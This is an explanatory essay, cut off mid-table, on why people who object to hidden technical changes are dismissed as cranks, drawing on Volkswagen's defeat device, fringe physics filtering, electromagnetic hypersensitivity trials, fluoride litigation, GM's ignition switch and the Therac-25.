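# Why people who object to hidden technical changes are dismissed as cranks

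## What a hidden change is, and what it means to be called a crank

People who rely on a technical system sometimes notice that it has got worse before its maker has announced any change. When they complain, the maker, experts and even other users may treat the complaint as a misunderstanding, a user error or the work of a crank. Some of these complaints later prove correct and others mistaken. Such disputes have arisen over car engines, accounting software and, in 2026, limits that users of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 could not see. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have offered competing explanations of why people dismiss objectors, and each explanation points to a different remedy.

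### Volkswagen's diesel software

Before a manufacturer can sell a car in the United States, the model has to pass a laboratory emissions test. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers, called a dynamometer, that keep it in place. Volkswagen admitted, in a statement of facts attached to its January 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, that it had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised this schedule. Engineers later added a check on the steering wheel, which the driver doesn't turn during the test. When the software detected a test, the car met the American limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), smog-forming gases that can trigger asthma attacks. On the road, the software cut back the emission controls and NOx rose far above the limit. American law calls such a mechanism a defeat device, and the Environmental Protection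 Agency (EPA) will not certify a car that has one.

The discrepancy came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The award was about $69,387, and the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides from the university's engine laboratory, CAFEE (2019). The team drove five routes in California with a portable analyser on board, and took the Passat on a further trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a mountain route. Yet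 both Volkswagens passed the standard roller test at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator.

The set-up had already ruled out some innocent explanations. A scan found no fault codes, and the engines were warm, so the extra NOx that a diesel normally emits from a cold start was not a factor. Time's *This Small Study Helped Expose Volkswagen's Deception* reports that the engineers still suspected their own work before they suspected the cars. In the same article, the team leader, Daniel Carder, recalls that Volkswagen questioned the data when his team presented it at a public forum.

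Some Volkswagen employees knew of the results by March 2014, two months before the date on the final report. Engineers formed a task force, and supervisors chose to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen staff gave CARB false reasons for the gap between road and laboratory results, including driving patterns and technical issues. The company also told CARB the problem was an easily solved technical glitch, according to Reuters reporting in Fortune's *Regulators were skeptical about Volkswagen for months* (2015). In April 2015, Volkswagen recalled diesel cars in California for a software update. The exchange lasted more than 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

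It ended when the regulators threatened to withhold certification from the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions from his superiors, told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that some of the cars treated emissions differently on test rollers and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes the notice that informed the public on 18 September. It covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The often-repeated figure of 40 comes from the regulators; the university's own summary gives a maximum of 35. Cars with larger engines later brought the American total to about 590,000, according to the EPA's *Learn About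 Volkswagen Violations*, and Volkswagen acknowledged similar software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

### Degrees of concealment

A hidden change is a change to a technical system that nobody tells the affected people about, or that its maker mentions only where few would look. The defeat device in a new Jetta was strictly a hidden feature, because it was there from the day of sale. But Volkswagen also made a hidden change when it used maintenance visits to load the steering-wheel check into cars people already owned.

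Concealment comes in degrees, and an objector's position differs with each. At one extreme, the maker discloses nothing about the change. Volkswagen's staff described their emission controls to regulators in detail but left out the software designed to pass the standard emissions test. Outsiders could then learn of the software only by watching how the cars behaved. Canis, Lattanzio and colleagues (2016), in *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act*, conclude that only nonstandard testing could have exposed it.

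A maker may also disclose a change where hardly anyone will read about it, such as in release notes, revised terms of service or a technical filing. American rules required carmakers to list and justify, in each application for certification, every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed and temperature. If a carmaker had listed a device honestly, the EPA's engineers would have known about it, but almost no drivers would have. An objector with patience and some idea of where to look can find proof of a change disclosed this way, but the maker can reply that it never hid anything.

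A maker may also announce a change but leave out the detail that matters. Volkswagen told customers and regulators that the software update of around 2014 would improve the cars. This was partly true. Exhaust parts had been failing, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road and straining them. The update was meant to relieve the strain by making the software better at distinguishing a test from ordinary driving. The California recall notice of 2015, which promised that emissions would be "optimized and operating efficiently", was no more informative. This degree of hiding can be the most awkward for an objector, because owners who complain after hearing of an improvement are contradicting an official account, whereas owners who hear nothing can at least ask whether there was a change.

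### What the word "crank" does

A crank is a person whose claims other people think not worth examining, because of who makes them or how. Someone who calls a claim mistaken is expected to have examined it, or at least to do so if asked. Calling the speaker a crank is a decision, made before any examination, that the claim doesn't deserve one. The examination then usually doesn't happen, so no one finds evidence that might show the label is wrong.

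People call objectors cranks, or something politer, partly because checking their claims is expensive. The West Virginia engineers needed a grant, time on a state laboratory's rollers, and measuring equipment. Carder told Kimball (2015), in *The research team that caught Volkswagen*, that the equipment took two men eight hours to install. Nobody had previously reported on-road emissions for diesel passenger cars in the United States, and Carder assumed that nobody had been looking. A Jetta owner who insisted in 2011 that her car was dirtier than advertised would have been right, but she would have had no measurements to support her claim and a federal certificate to contradict it.

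Objectors can be dismissed in several ways, which do different kinds of harm. When people ignore an objector, the claim goes unanswered. Ridicule also discourages others from making the same claim. Blame treats the complainer as the source of the fault. Volkswagen did this to a small degree when it cited "driving patterns", which moved the problem from the car to the way somebody drove it. Punishment takes something from the objector, such as a job, a contract or their freedom. The Post Office prosecuted British sub-postmasters over shortfalls in its Horizon accounting system, and some went to prison.

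The West Virginia team seems to have met none of these in a strong form. Nobody appears to have called them cranks, and Volkswagen answered them politely but falsely for a year and a half. In May 2006 one of Volkswagen's own engineers warned colleagues by email that the software was pure test-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in the American project. That autumn others took their objections to the head of engine development, who decided in November to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. More employees raised concerns before a supervisor approved the steering-wheel check in April 2013. Their superiors understood the objection and overruled it, which is a different failure from mistaking a sound warning for nonsense.

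### Effect, cause and motive

Most objections combine three claims: that something got worse (the effect), that a particular change made it worse (the cause), and that someone did it on purpose (the motive). Each needs its own evidence. Careful measurement from outside the system can establish an effect. To establish a cause, someone usually has to see inside the system or vary its conditions one at a time. Almost the only evidence for a motive is documents and the testimony of people who were there.

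Thompson and colleagues reported what the cars emitted and said little about why. They limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not allege cheating in their summary or conclusions. They offered a technical explanation for one part of the pattern, a further rise in the Jetta's NOx while its soot filter was cleaning itself, but called it speculation. "We don't know why, but it's there," Carder said afterwards in Time's *The Man Who Brought Down Volkswagen*, and he told Kimball that the team could not distinguish deliberate manipulation from a technical failure. They were also being cautious. John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation suspected a defeat device immediately, according to MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* (2015), and others on the project came to suspect cheating too. They kept quiet because, in German's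 words, one does not accuse a company of that "unless you're absolutely sure". This caution probably helped them, because Volkswagen could dispute the cause, and did, but had no reckless accusation to rebut.

An objector can easily be right about one of the three and wrong about another. For example, a driver whose exhaust system failed in 2012 might have concluded that Volkswagen had fitted shoddy parts. The effect was real, but if the company's engineers were right, the parts were failing because the car had been running its emission controls for longer than Volkswagen had designed it to. Hardly any driver would have guessed that. Mistakes about motive are even easier to make. Canis and colleagues note that the International Council on Clean Transportation had found other makers' diesels over the NOx limits in real use, and that as of February 2016 only Volkswagen stood accused of using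 defeat devices. Someone who measured high emissions from one of those other cars and alleged fraud would have been right about the effect and, as far as anyone then knew, wrong about the motive. A listener who rejects the whole complaint because of the fraud allegation also rejects a correct measurement. A listener can just as easily make the opposite mistake and accept the allegation because the measurement is correct.

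### Six explanations, and where they part

Why, then, do people turn objectors away? There are six main answers.

- Most objections are mistaken, so people with limited time are right to dismiss most of them.
- The maker holds the code, the records and the test data, so even an objector who is right cannot prove it.
- Listeners judge the speaker's standing instead of the evidence, and give too little belief to people who have little of it.
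- Members of a group take their view from one another and turn on whoever disturbs the agreement.
- Organisations grow used to warning signs, and their routines keep bad news away from the people who could act on it.
- Companies and officials discredit objectors on purpose, to protect themselves.

More than one of these can hold in a single case, but they disagree, first of all, about how often objectors are right. If nearly every complaint about a product is wrong, it is sensible to dismiss complaints by habit, even if that occasionally means missing a correct one. The Volkswagen case can't show how often objectors are right, because it is famous for an objection that held up. Time reports a precedent from 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines were caught using defeat devices and paid $83 million in civil penalties. But the other diesels over the limit suggest that the base rate,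 the share of objections that turn out correct, has to be worked out separately for effect and for motive, since it may be high for one and low for the other.

People also disagree about whether evidence or standing decides who is believed. The West Virginia engineers had both, so their success could support either view. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an essay on warnings about technology, lists a reliable or privileged source among the marks of a warning that works, along with vividness and a threat that crosses borders. Its leading example is the letter on atomic weapons that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt in 1939, which is weak support for a general rule. But the essay also says that people have heard so many warnings since 1945 that they risk going numb, and a numb audience may ignore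 a distinguished speaker too.

A dismissal may not require anyone to intend it. Volkswagen supervisors plainly intended to hide the device, and in 2012 two of them told engineers to destroy a document that illustrated how it worked, but hiding a fact is different from attacking the person who points to it. The EPA's failure to notice the device for six years required no bad intent from the agency. An EPA official told Time that the agency had mainly road-tested heavy trucks, which produced most of the emissions.

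Finally, the explanations differ on whether rules can change the outcome. Volkswagen already had to disclose every such device, yet it signed false applications year after year. The company gave way because regulators had the power to keep its 2016 models off the market. The regulators had a reason to use that power because a university laboratory had published a measurement. They got their first honest answer from an employee who departed from the script his supervisors had approved the day before.

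## The view that most objectors deserve to be dismissed

Anyone who receives many objections has to leave most of them unexamined, because the people able to check them usually have other work. Some people defend dismissing objections by habit because most are wrong. They accept, with regret, that a sound objection will occasionally be dismissed too, but they don't think this shows prejudice or bad faith, since any policy short of checking everything would have the same result.

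### How physicists sort papers

Physicists have been doing this sorting for decades. Authors post some 70 to 80% of physics journal papers first on arXiv, an online server that Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991 for researchers to share work before publication. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes the series of barriers arXiv put up when amateurs with theories of the universe wanted to use it too. Moderators ask whether a competent journal editor would even send a paper to referees, because referees, as Ginsparg put it, are "a scarce resource". Since October 1996 they have diverted some papers to a section called general physics, mostly by conventionally trained authors whose work had taken a direction that no longer interested their colleagues. Since January 2004 newcomers have also needed established authors to vouch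 for them or, in some cases, an academic affiliation. At the time of the study, about 3,500 papers a month went into the specialist physics sections and about 30 into general physics.

Collins and colleagues call these criteria "essentially social", since they mostly test whether the author is one of the group. Ginsparg similarly defined the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". There is a practical reason for such criteria, even if they sound like snobbery. Many fringe physicists have good qualifications, some hold university posts, and their papers look like anyone else's. An outsider comparing two papers often couldn't tell which one the profession ignores. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017), the published version of the study, calls the insider's skill "domain discrimination", a feel for what to take seriously that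 people pick up by working in a field and can't fully put into words.

Collins once pressed a group of gravitational-wave scientists to say why they had ignored a published paper that attacked the basis of their work. They answered that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the author had achieved little in science, that the journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of names, and that it was a typical anti-relativity paper of a kind long out of date. Only the last reason concerns the paper's content, and in giving these reasons they did not identify a mistake in it.

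Dismissing most objectors without investigation seems unavoidable. When physicists announced the detection of gravitational waves in 2016, after spending roughly a billion dollars, fringe critics posted at least two full papers with objections or rival interpretations within days. A funding agency that had to investigate every such paper before paying for the next detector could never fund it. Collins and colleagues conclude that policy-makers in a democracy should start from the consensus of mainstream scientists, though they admit that this consensus is a social product and sometimes wrong.

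For long periods physicists did not regard the foundations of quantum theory as a respectable subject, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. The historian David Kaiser argues that this work later proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) makes a more immediate complaint, that arXiv moves unorthodox papers out of a widely read astrophysics section into general physics, "which is hardly read by anybody", and answers requests for an explanation with stock phrases. Luis Reyes-Galindo, in *Automating the Horae* (2016), adds that the move can damage an author's standing among physicists whatever the moderators' reason. Readers who find a paper in that section may assume the moderators thought it was poor, when they may only have thought that the topic would interest few people.

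### The arithmetic of a filter

An invented example shows the strength and limits of the argument for filtering. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints about hidden changes to its product, and 20 of them are true. It uses a quick filter, such as whether the complainer seems to know the product, which passes 90% of the true complaints and 5% of the false ones. The filter then passes 18 true complaints and 49 false ones, so 27% of the 67 that pass are true.

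By most standards this filter is excellent, because it has raised the share of true complaints from 2% to 27%. Yet a manager who disbelieves every complaint that reaches her desk will still be right nearly three times in four. The main reason is the low base rate. With 980 false complaints in the pile, even a small error rate lets through more false ones than there are true ones to find.

But the manager has to decide what to do as well as what to believe, so she needs to know how bad her mistakes would be. Suppose that checking a complaint always gives the right answer, and that missing a true complaint is 200 times as bad as having to check one.

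| Policy | Checks made | True complaints missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check only what the filter passes | 67 | 2 | 467 |

Checking all 1,000 complaints costs a quarter as much as checking none, even though 98% of them are wrong. At these prices, a check pays for itself whenever the chance that a complaint is true exceeds 1 in 200. The manager can therefore be right to expect each complaint to be wrong and still have good reason to check it. People often use the base-rate argument to justify not checking complaints, when it only justifies doubting them.

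Defenders of filtering have a case in the last row, where filtering complaints first and checking the rest is the cheapest of the three policies. Only two of the 933 rejected complaints are true, so the company would spend 933 on checking them to save 400.

The result, however, assumes that the filter passes 90% of the true complaints. Checking everything becomes cheaper if the filter passes fewer than about 77%, or if a missed complaint costs more than about 467. A company can find out how many true complaints its filter passes only by checking some of the complaints it rejects. If the company never does, the filter will appear to work perfectly, because nobody will hear of the true complaints it rejected.

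Real checks do sometimes cost very little beside what they find, as the West Virginia road tests of Volkswagen's diesels did.

### Testing electromagnetic hypersensitivity

Researchers have closely studied one large group of complaints and found them mistaken. Some people report headaches, nausea, tingling or poor sleep when they are near phones, masts and other devices that emit electromagnetic fields. They often call the condition electromagnetic hypersensitivity. The World Health Organization prefers "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields", where "idiopathic" means the cause is unknown. *Physiological changes and symptoms associated with short-term exposure to electromagnetic fields* cites surveys in which 3.2% of people in California, 5% in Switzerland and, in 2007, 13.3% in Taiwan reported the condition.

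Many sufferers say that they react within minutes, which makes the claim easy to test. Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, recruited 56 people who called themselves sensitive and 120 who did not. In the first session, participants knew when a signal like that of a phone mast was on. Twelve of the sensitive group and 6 of the others then withdrew. The rest went on to sessions in which neither they nor the experimenters knew whether the signal was real or a sham. Throughout, the team recorded well-being, symptoms, heart rate, blood pulse and skin conductance. If the field causes the symptoms, they should appear when the signal is on, but if expecting harm causes them, which doctors call the nocebo effect, they should appear when people believe it is on.

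The 2025 article *Electrohypersensitivity* cites a recent review of 40 such experiments. The review found that, in blind tests, people with the condition could not detect a field better than chance, and their symptoms did not differ from those of control groups.

Critics of these experiments say that a laboratory session can't capture harm that builds up over years. *Electrohypersensitivity* accepts this, but notes that many sufferers describe quick reactions, which the experiments do test, and that observational studies of long-term exposure have found no link either, though with less certainty. *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging*, a report by scientists who take the condition to be physical, argues that a person's own account of symptoms can't settle the matter, and that stray fields in the test room may have hidden real reactions. The argument about stray fields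 is hard to reconcile with daily life, where people blame a particular phone or mast even though there are many other sources around them. Critics also say that group averages could hide a few people who really are sensitive. Baliatsas, Van Kamp and colleagues (2012), in *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (IEI-EMF)*, give this some support, because they found that researchers had no validated criteria for deciding who has the condition.

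Researchers took such objections seriously enough to change their methods. An Australian research centre, whose work *Bioelectromagnetics Research within an Australian Context* describes, analyses each person's results separately and tests people where they feel safe, such as in their own homes. Schmiedchen, Driessen and Oftedal (2019), in *Methodological limitations in experimental studies on symptom development*, reviewed the experiments for flaws that could have produced false positives or false negatives.

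The sufferers are ill, some of them severely, but they seem to be wrong about the cause, since the evidence so far does not implicate the fields. (The 2023 dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse involved a similar gap between effect and cause.) It took dozens of experiments to learn this about the sufferers, and nobody could have learned it by asking whether they seemed sensible. Those experiments now entitle a doctor to doubt the next patient who blames a phone mast, but they are not evidence about other kinds of complaint.

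### Counting false alarms

Measuring how often warnings are mistaken requires a fair sample of warnings. The closest attempt is a chapter for the European Environment Agency by Hansen and Tickner (2013), *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often governments had regulated because of a false alarm, a warning of harm that later evidence shows to be mistaken. For an earlier volume, in 2001, the editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples, but no suitable ones emerged.

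This time the two researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless alarm. More than half came from four works, whose authors mostly thought that governments regulate too much. The researchers compared each case with the conclusions of scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if the authorities had imposed a measure and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

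Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions: the American swine flu programme of 1976, the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner judged that 28 of the others, including acid rain, were real risks and that 32 were unsettled. The authorities had never acted in 11 cases, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly in seven, and the real issue in six was a trade-off between two risks.

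The swine flu alarm of 1976 was false but looked reasonable. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Three theories of the time about flu cycles pointed to an epidemic the following winter. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The programme caused some deaths. The objector in this case was a member of the vaccine advisory committee who doubted the alarm and suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this, although by some accounts a few members rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long.

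Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that people should stop fearing them, but their sample can't support that. It consists of alarms that critics had chosen to write about, so it leaves out warnings that everybody ignored and has since forgotten. The condition that a government must have acted also excludes alarms that officials were right to reject. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because large studies found no association. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the claim is among the 11 cases in which nobody regulated. If all 11 were mistaken, there would be 15 false alarms against 28 real risks. That assumption is generous to the critics, since official inaction doesn't prove that a risk is absent. The strict standard for "false" also puts doubtful cases in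 the unsettled group. Mobile phones are there because of open questions about cancer after long use, which is a separate issue from whether anyone can feel the signal. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The study does measure how reliable the critics of these alarms were. In at least 28 of its 88 examples, people who had publicly dismissed the alarm as groundless were wrong. This is also a base rate, but only for confident dismissals that reached print, which may be no more typical of dismissals in general than the 88 alarms are of warnings. Records of whistleblowers have a similar selection problem.

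### Fluoride in drinking water

Hansen and Tickner also counted the alarm over fluoridated water among those nobody had acted on. The critics whose claims they were checking had listed it in 1998 as one of the great unfounded health scares. It has since become much harder to classify.

American water systems began adding fluoride in 1945 to protect teeth, and more than three-quarters of the population now drinks fluoridated public water. Some opponents in the 1950s and 1960s were easy to laugh at because they called fluoridation a communist plot. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), Stanley Kubrick gave that belief to a deranged general who starts a nuclear war. Health officials counted fluoridation among the great public health achievements of the century. The claim of a plot was baseless, but it was about motive and had no bearing on whether fluoride harms people or at what dose. A listener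 who had already decided that the objectors were cranks had little reason to consider that question.

In 2016 campaign groups asked the EPA to ban fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, arguing that fluoride harms the developing brain even at the level health officials recommend, 0.7 milligrams per litre. The EPA, which permits up to 4 milligrams, refused in 2017, and the groups sued. Judge Edward Chen heard the case in 2020, then waited for a review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. The review appeared in August 2024. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, it linked "higher levels" of fluoride to lower IQ in children and called for more research on the lower levels typical of American tap water. The American Academy of Pediatrics was among those who questioned the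 review's validity.

Chen went further in September 2024, ruling that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children. Regulators normally want people's exposure to a substance to be well below the level at which it does harm, and Chen found the gap too small for fluoride. Legal Newsline's *SF fed judge overstepped in ordering EPA to review fluoride water limits* reports that he relied on an estimate that children lose one IQ point for every 0.28 milligrams per litre of fluoride in their mothers' urine during pregnancy, and that the American median is about 0.8. The ruling "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious", in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*, but it found a risk large enough that the law required the EPA to respond.

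On 21 May 2026 an appeals court threw out the ruling for procedural reasons. Both sides had asked Chen to decide on the evidence from the first trial. The appeals judges held that he had abused his discretion by waiting for the review and holding a second trial to consider it. They sent the case back to him and told him to use only the first trial's evidence and to decide whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue. The campaigners then asked the court to reconsider, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, a sympathetic article in The Defender.

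Without waiting for the courts, Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. By May 2026, bills to ban it were pending in ten more states, while the legislatures of Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota had rejected bans. The EPA is also reviewing the science ahead of its usual schedule, under which the next review was due in 2030. In January 2026 it published a preliminary plan and a literature survey for public comment, and it has since released a protocol for assessing fluoride's toxicity, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*.

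The opponents' record depends on what they claimed. A federal review now supports those who said that fluoride might affect children's brains at high doses, but no one has proved or refuted the claim that ordinary American tap water lowers IQ. Someone who had spent decades dismissing all the opponents together would have been right that there was no plot, but would have had no way of noticing that one of the other claims deserved checking.

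### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), the security experts Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy try to build a better filter that would pick out such claims early. The title refers to Cassandra, who in Greek myth could foresee the fall of Troy but could not get anyone to believe her. The book has seven case studies of what Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) quotes as "accurate visions of looming disasters" that people in authority failed to heed.

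Clarke and Eddy derive a template from these cases. Its criteria fall under four headings, which Clarke listed for Big Think: the person who gives the warning, the decision-maker who receives it, the issue itself, and the critics. By these criteria, sound warnings come from recognised experts with data. Clarke told MIT News that such people give their data to others in the field and ask them to prove it wrong. Other criteria are meant to catch bad reasons for disbelief, such as "first occurrence syndrome", the habit of discounting a disaster because nothing like it has happened before. Clarke also observes that decision-makers ask which other experts agree, and that someone who sees a danger early will have few names to offer. That is a fair criticism of the physicists' method, which depends on agreement within the group.

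The problem with the criteria is that they come from searching history for Cassandras, as Big Think describes it, and looking for what those people had in common. In the invented example above, suppose that 90% of the true complaints come from a qualified person with data. If only 5% of the false ones do, the trait is useful, and 27% of the complaints that have it will be true. If half of the false ones do, 18 true complaints and 490 false ones will have the trait, so fewer than 4% of those will be true. Case studies of warnings that came true can supply the 90%. Estimating the share of false complaints with the trait requires studying qualified people with data who predicted disasters that never happened, and someone writing a book about Cassandras has no reason to look for them. The government scientists who expected swine flu in 1976 are one example, and they had credentials, data and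 three theories.

In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor thinks Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but is not convinced that they have explained how they do it. Like the physicists, they may be using a skill they can't write down, in which case readers won't learn it from the template. Clarke is more confident in *Cultivating Cassandras*, where he calls the experts now warning of future disasters "very likely to be right" and wants governments to train a small group of officials to find such people. A fair test would be to apply the criteria to a large batch of current warnings, write down the verdicts, and count the hits and misses some years later.

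Willingness to be proved wrong is probably the most useful of the criteria, because it leads people to check a claim instead of judging it unchecked. But it requires the objector to have data to share. If a user says that a program has changed, and only its maker has the old version and the logs, she can offer very little for others to disprove, even if she is right.

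## The view that secrecy deprives objectors of proof

According to this view, objectors often fail to convince anyone because the maker holds the evidence that would settle the matter. Even an unprejudiced listener will find an objector's case unproved if she can show only what she has seen herself.

### What the objector is missing

To show what a change did, an objector has to compare the system before and after it, so she needs to know when it happened. One statistical method for making this comparison is interrupted time series regression. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial on the method, requires a clear division between the two periods and uses the example of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. A user who thinks her software has been worse "since about the spring" has no such division.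 She can try different dates until the figures look bad, and a sceptic can point this out.

A missing date can hinder people inside the company too. The ignition switch in General Motors' Chevrolet Cobalt turned too easily, and when it slipped out of position the engine stalled and the airbags stopped working. In 2006 the engineer in charge of the switch approved a stiffer one but kept the old part number. Anton Valukas, whom GM asked to investigate its slow recall, told the United States Senate that GM's staff believed all model years had the same switch, and spent years wondering why the accident data changed so sharply with the 2008 models (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). One of them guessed that the switch had changed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), but the engineer denied it in 2009. He has since said under oath that he doesn't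 remember authorising the new switch, Fortune (2014) reports. GM's staff understood what had happened in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took switches apart and compared them.

The date of a change alone would show only that the trouble came after it. The maker usually holds the design, logs and test results that could show the cause. The plaintiff's expert managed without them because anyone can buy a switch and open it, but outsiders can't do the same with a program that runs on the company's own computers.

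The objector may also have no contact with others who have the same problem. Each person then looks for a local explanation, such as a typing mistake, a bad connection or a careless colleague. The Post Office told sub-postmasters with unexplained shortfalls that no one else had the problem.

An objector to a hidden change can say that something is wrong, but not when it started, how it works or who else is affected. If she persists and is asked why she has no evidence, she can only reply that the maker has it and won't release it. That is a claim about motive, and people also make it when there is no evidence because nothing happened, so listeners have trouble telling the two cases apart. Reasonable questions can thus push her from a modest claim about an effect to what sounds like a conspiracy theory.

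### One fault and four hundred

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the lack of contact matters. A thousand sites use the same machine, and each averages 0.2 unexplained faults a year, or one every five years. A hidden defect then doubles the rate to 0.4.

If faults occur independently and at a steady rate *r*, the chance that a site has exactly one in a year is *r* × e^(−*r*). That comes to 16.4% without the defect and 26.8% with it. Having one fault is therefore only weak evidence for the defect, since it is about 1.6 times as likely (26.8 ÷ 16.4) with the defect as without it. A manager who had put the chance of a defect at 2% should now put it at about 3%.

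| Faults at a site in one year | Sites, if there is no defect | Sites, if there is a defect | Factor in favour of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 819 | 670 | 0.8 |
| One | 164 | 268 | 1.6 |
| Two | 16 | 54 | 3.3 |
| Three or more | 1 | 8 | 6.9 |

Even with the defect, two-thirds of the sites have no faults that year, and their managers would honestly say they had noticed nothing. The eight sites with the most faults have the most to complain about, but one site in a thousand would have a year that bad even without the defect. The maker can truthfully tell each of the 268 sites with one fault that a single fault is not unusual.

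Across all thousand sites, the maker should receive about 200 reports in the year if there is no defect, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). It receives about 400, an excess of 14 standard deviations, which chance practically never produces. Anyone who holds the pooled records can therefore know about the defect, even though no single site has good grounds to believe in it. A smaller pool would also be enough to raise suspicion. For *n* sites the expected excess is √(0.2*n*) standard deviations, so 45 sites that compared notes could expect an excess of three, which would be a good reason to investigate.

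Hospitals use the same reasoning to watch for surgeons or departments whose patients die too often. *Debate* describes a method that scores each operation by how much better the result fits a raised death rate than a normal one. Deaths add to a running total and survivals subtract from it. By its formula, the death of a patient who had a 10% risk of dying is only 1.8 times as likely if the odds of death have doubled as if they are normal, which is too little to prove anything to the patient's family. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a related test to the records of 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The test raised six alerts, at three hospitals, for years in which deaths seemed too high. The state's reports had identified five such years, at two hospitals.

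Pooling has limits, though. The invented example assumes that somebody knows the normal rate and that sites report faults as readily after the change as before. If a rumour of a defect made every site twice as likely to report, the total would double without any defect. An excess of 14 standard deviations is evidence of an effect, but the cause may not be the one the objectors suspect.

### The Therac-25

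Hospitals had no records and no contact with one another when patients began to report burns from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. AECL had the machine on the market by late 1982, and five clinics in the United States and six in Canada installed one.

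The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. A filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength, so X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the machine fired at X-ray strength while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous overdose.

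The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the job. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly from older code. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. One operator later testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

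Operators had also learned to ignore the machine's error messages. It often stopped and displayed the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Leveson reports in *Medical Devices* that one clinic had about 40 stoppages for a low dose rate on some days. After most of them, the operator could press P, for "proceed", and continue.

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The doses below are later estimates in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills half the people who receive it.

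| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of one arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
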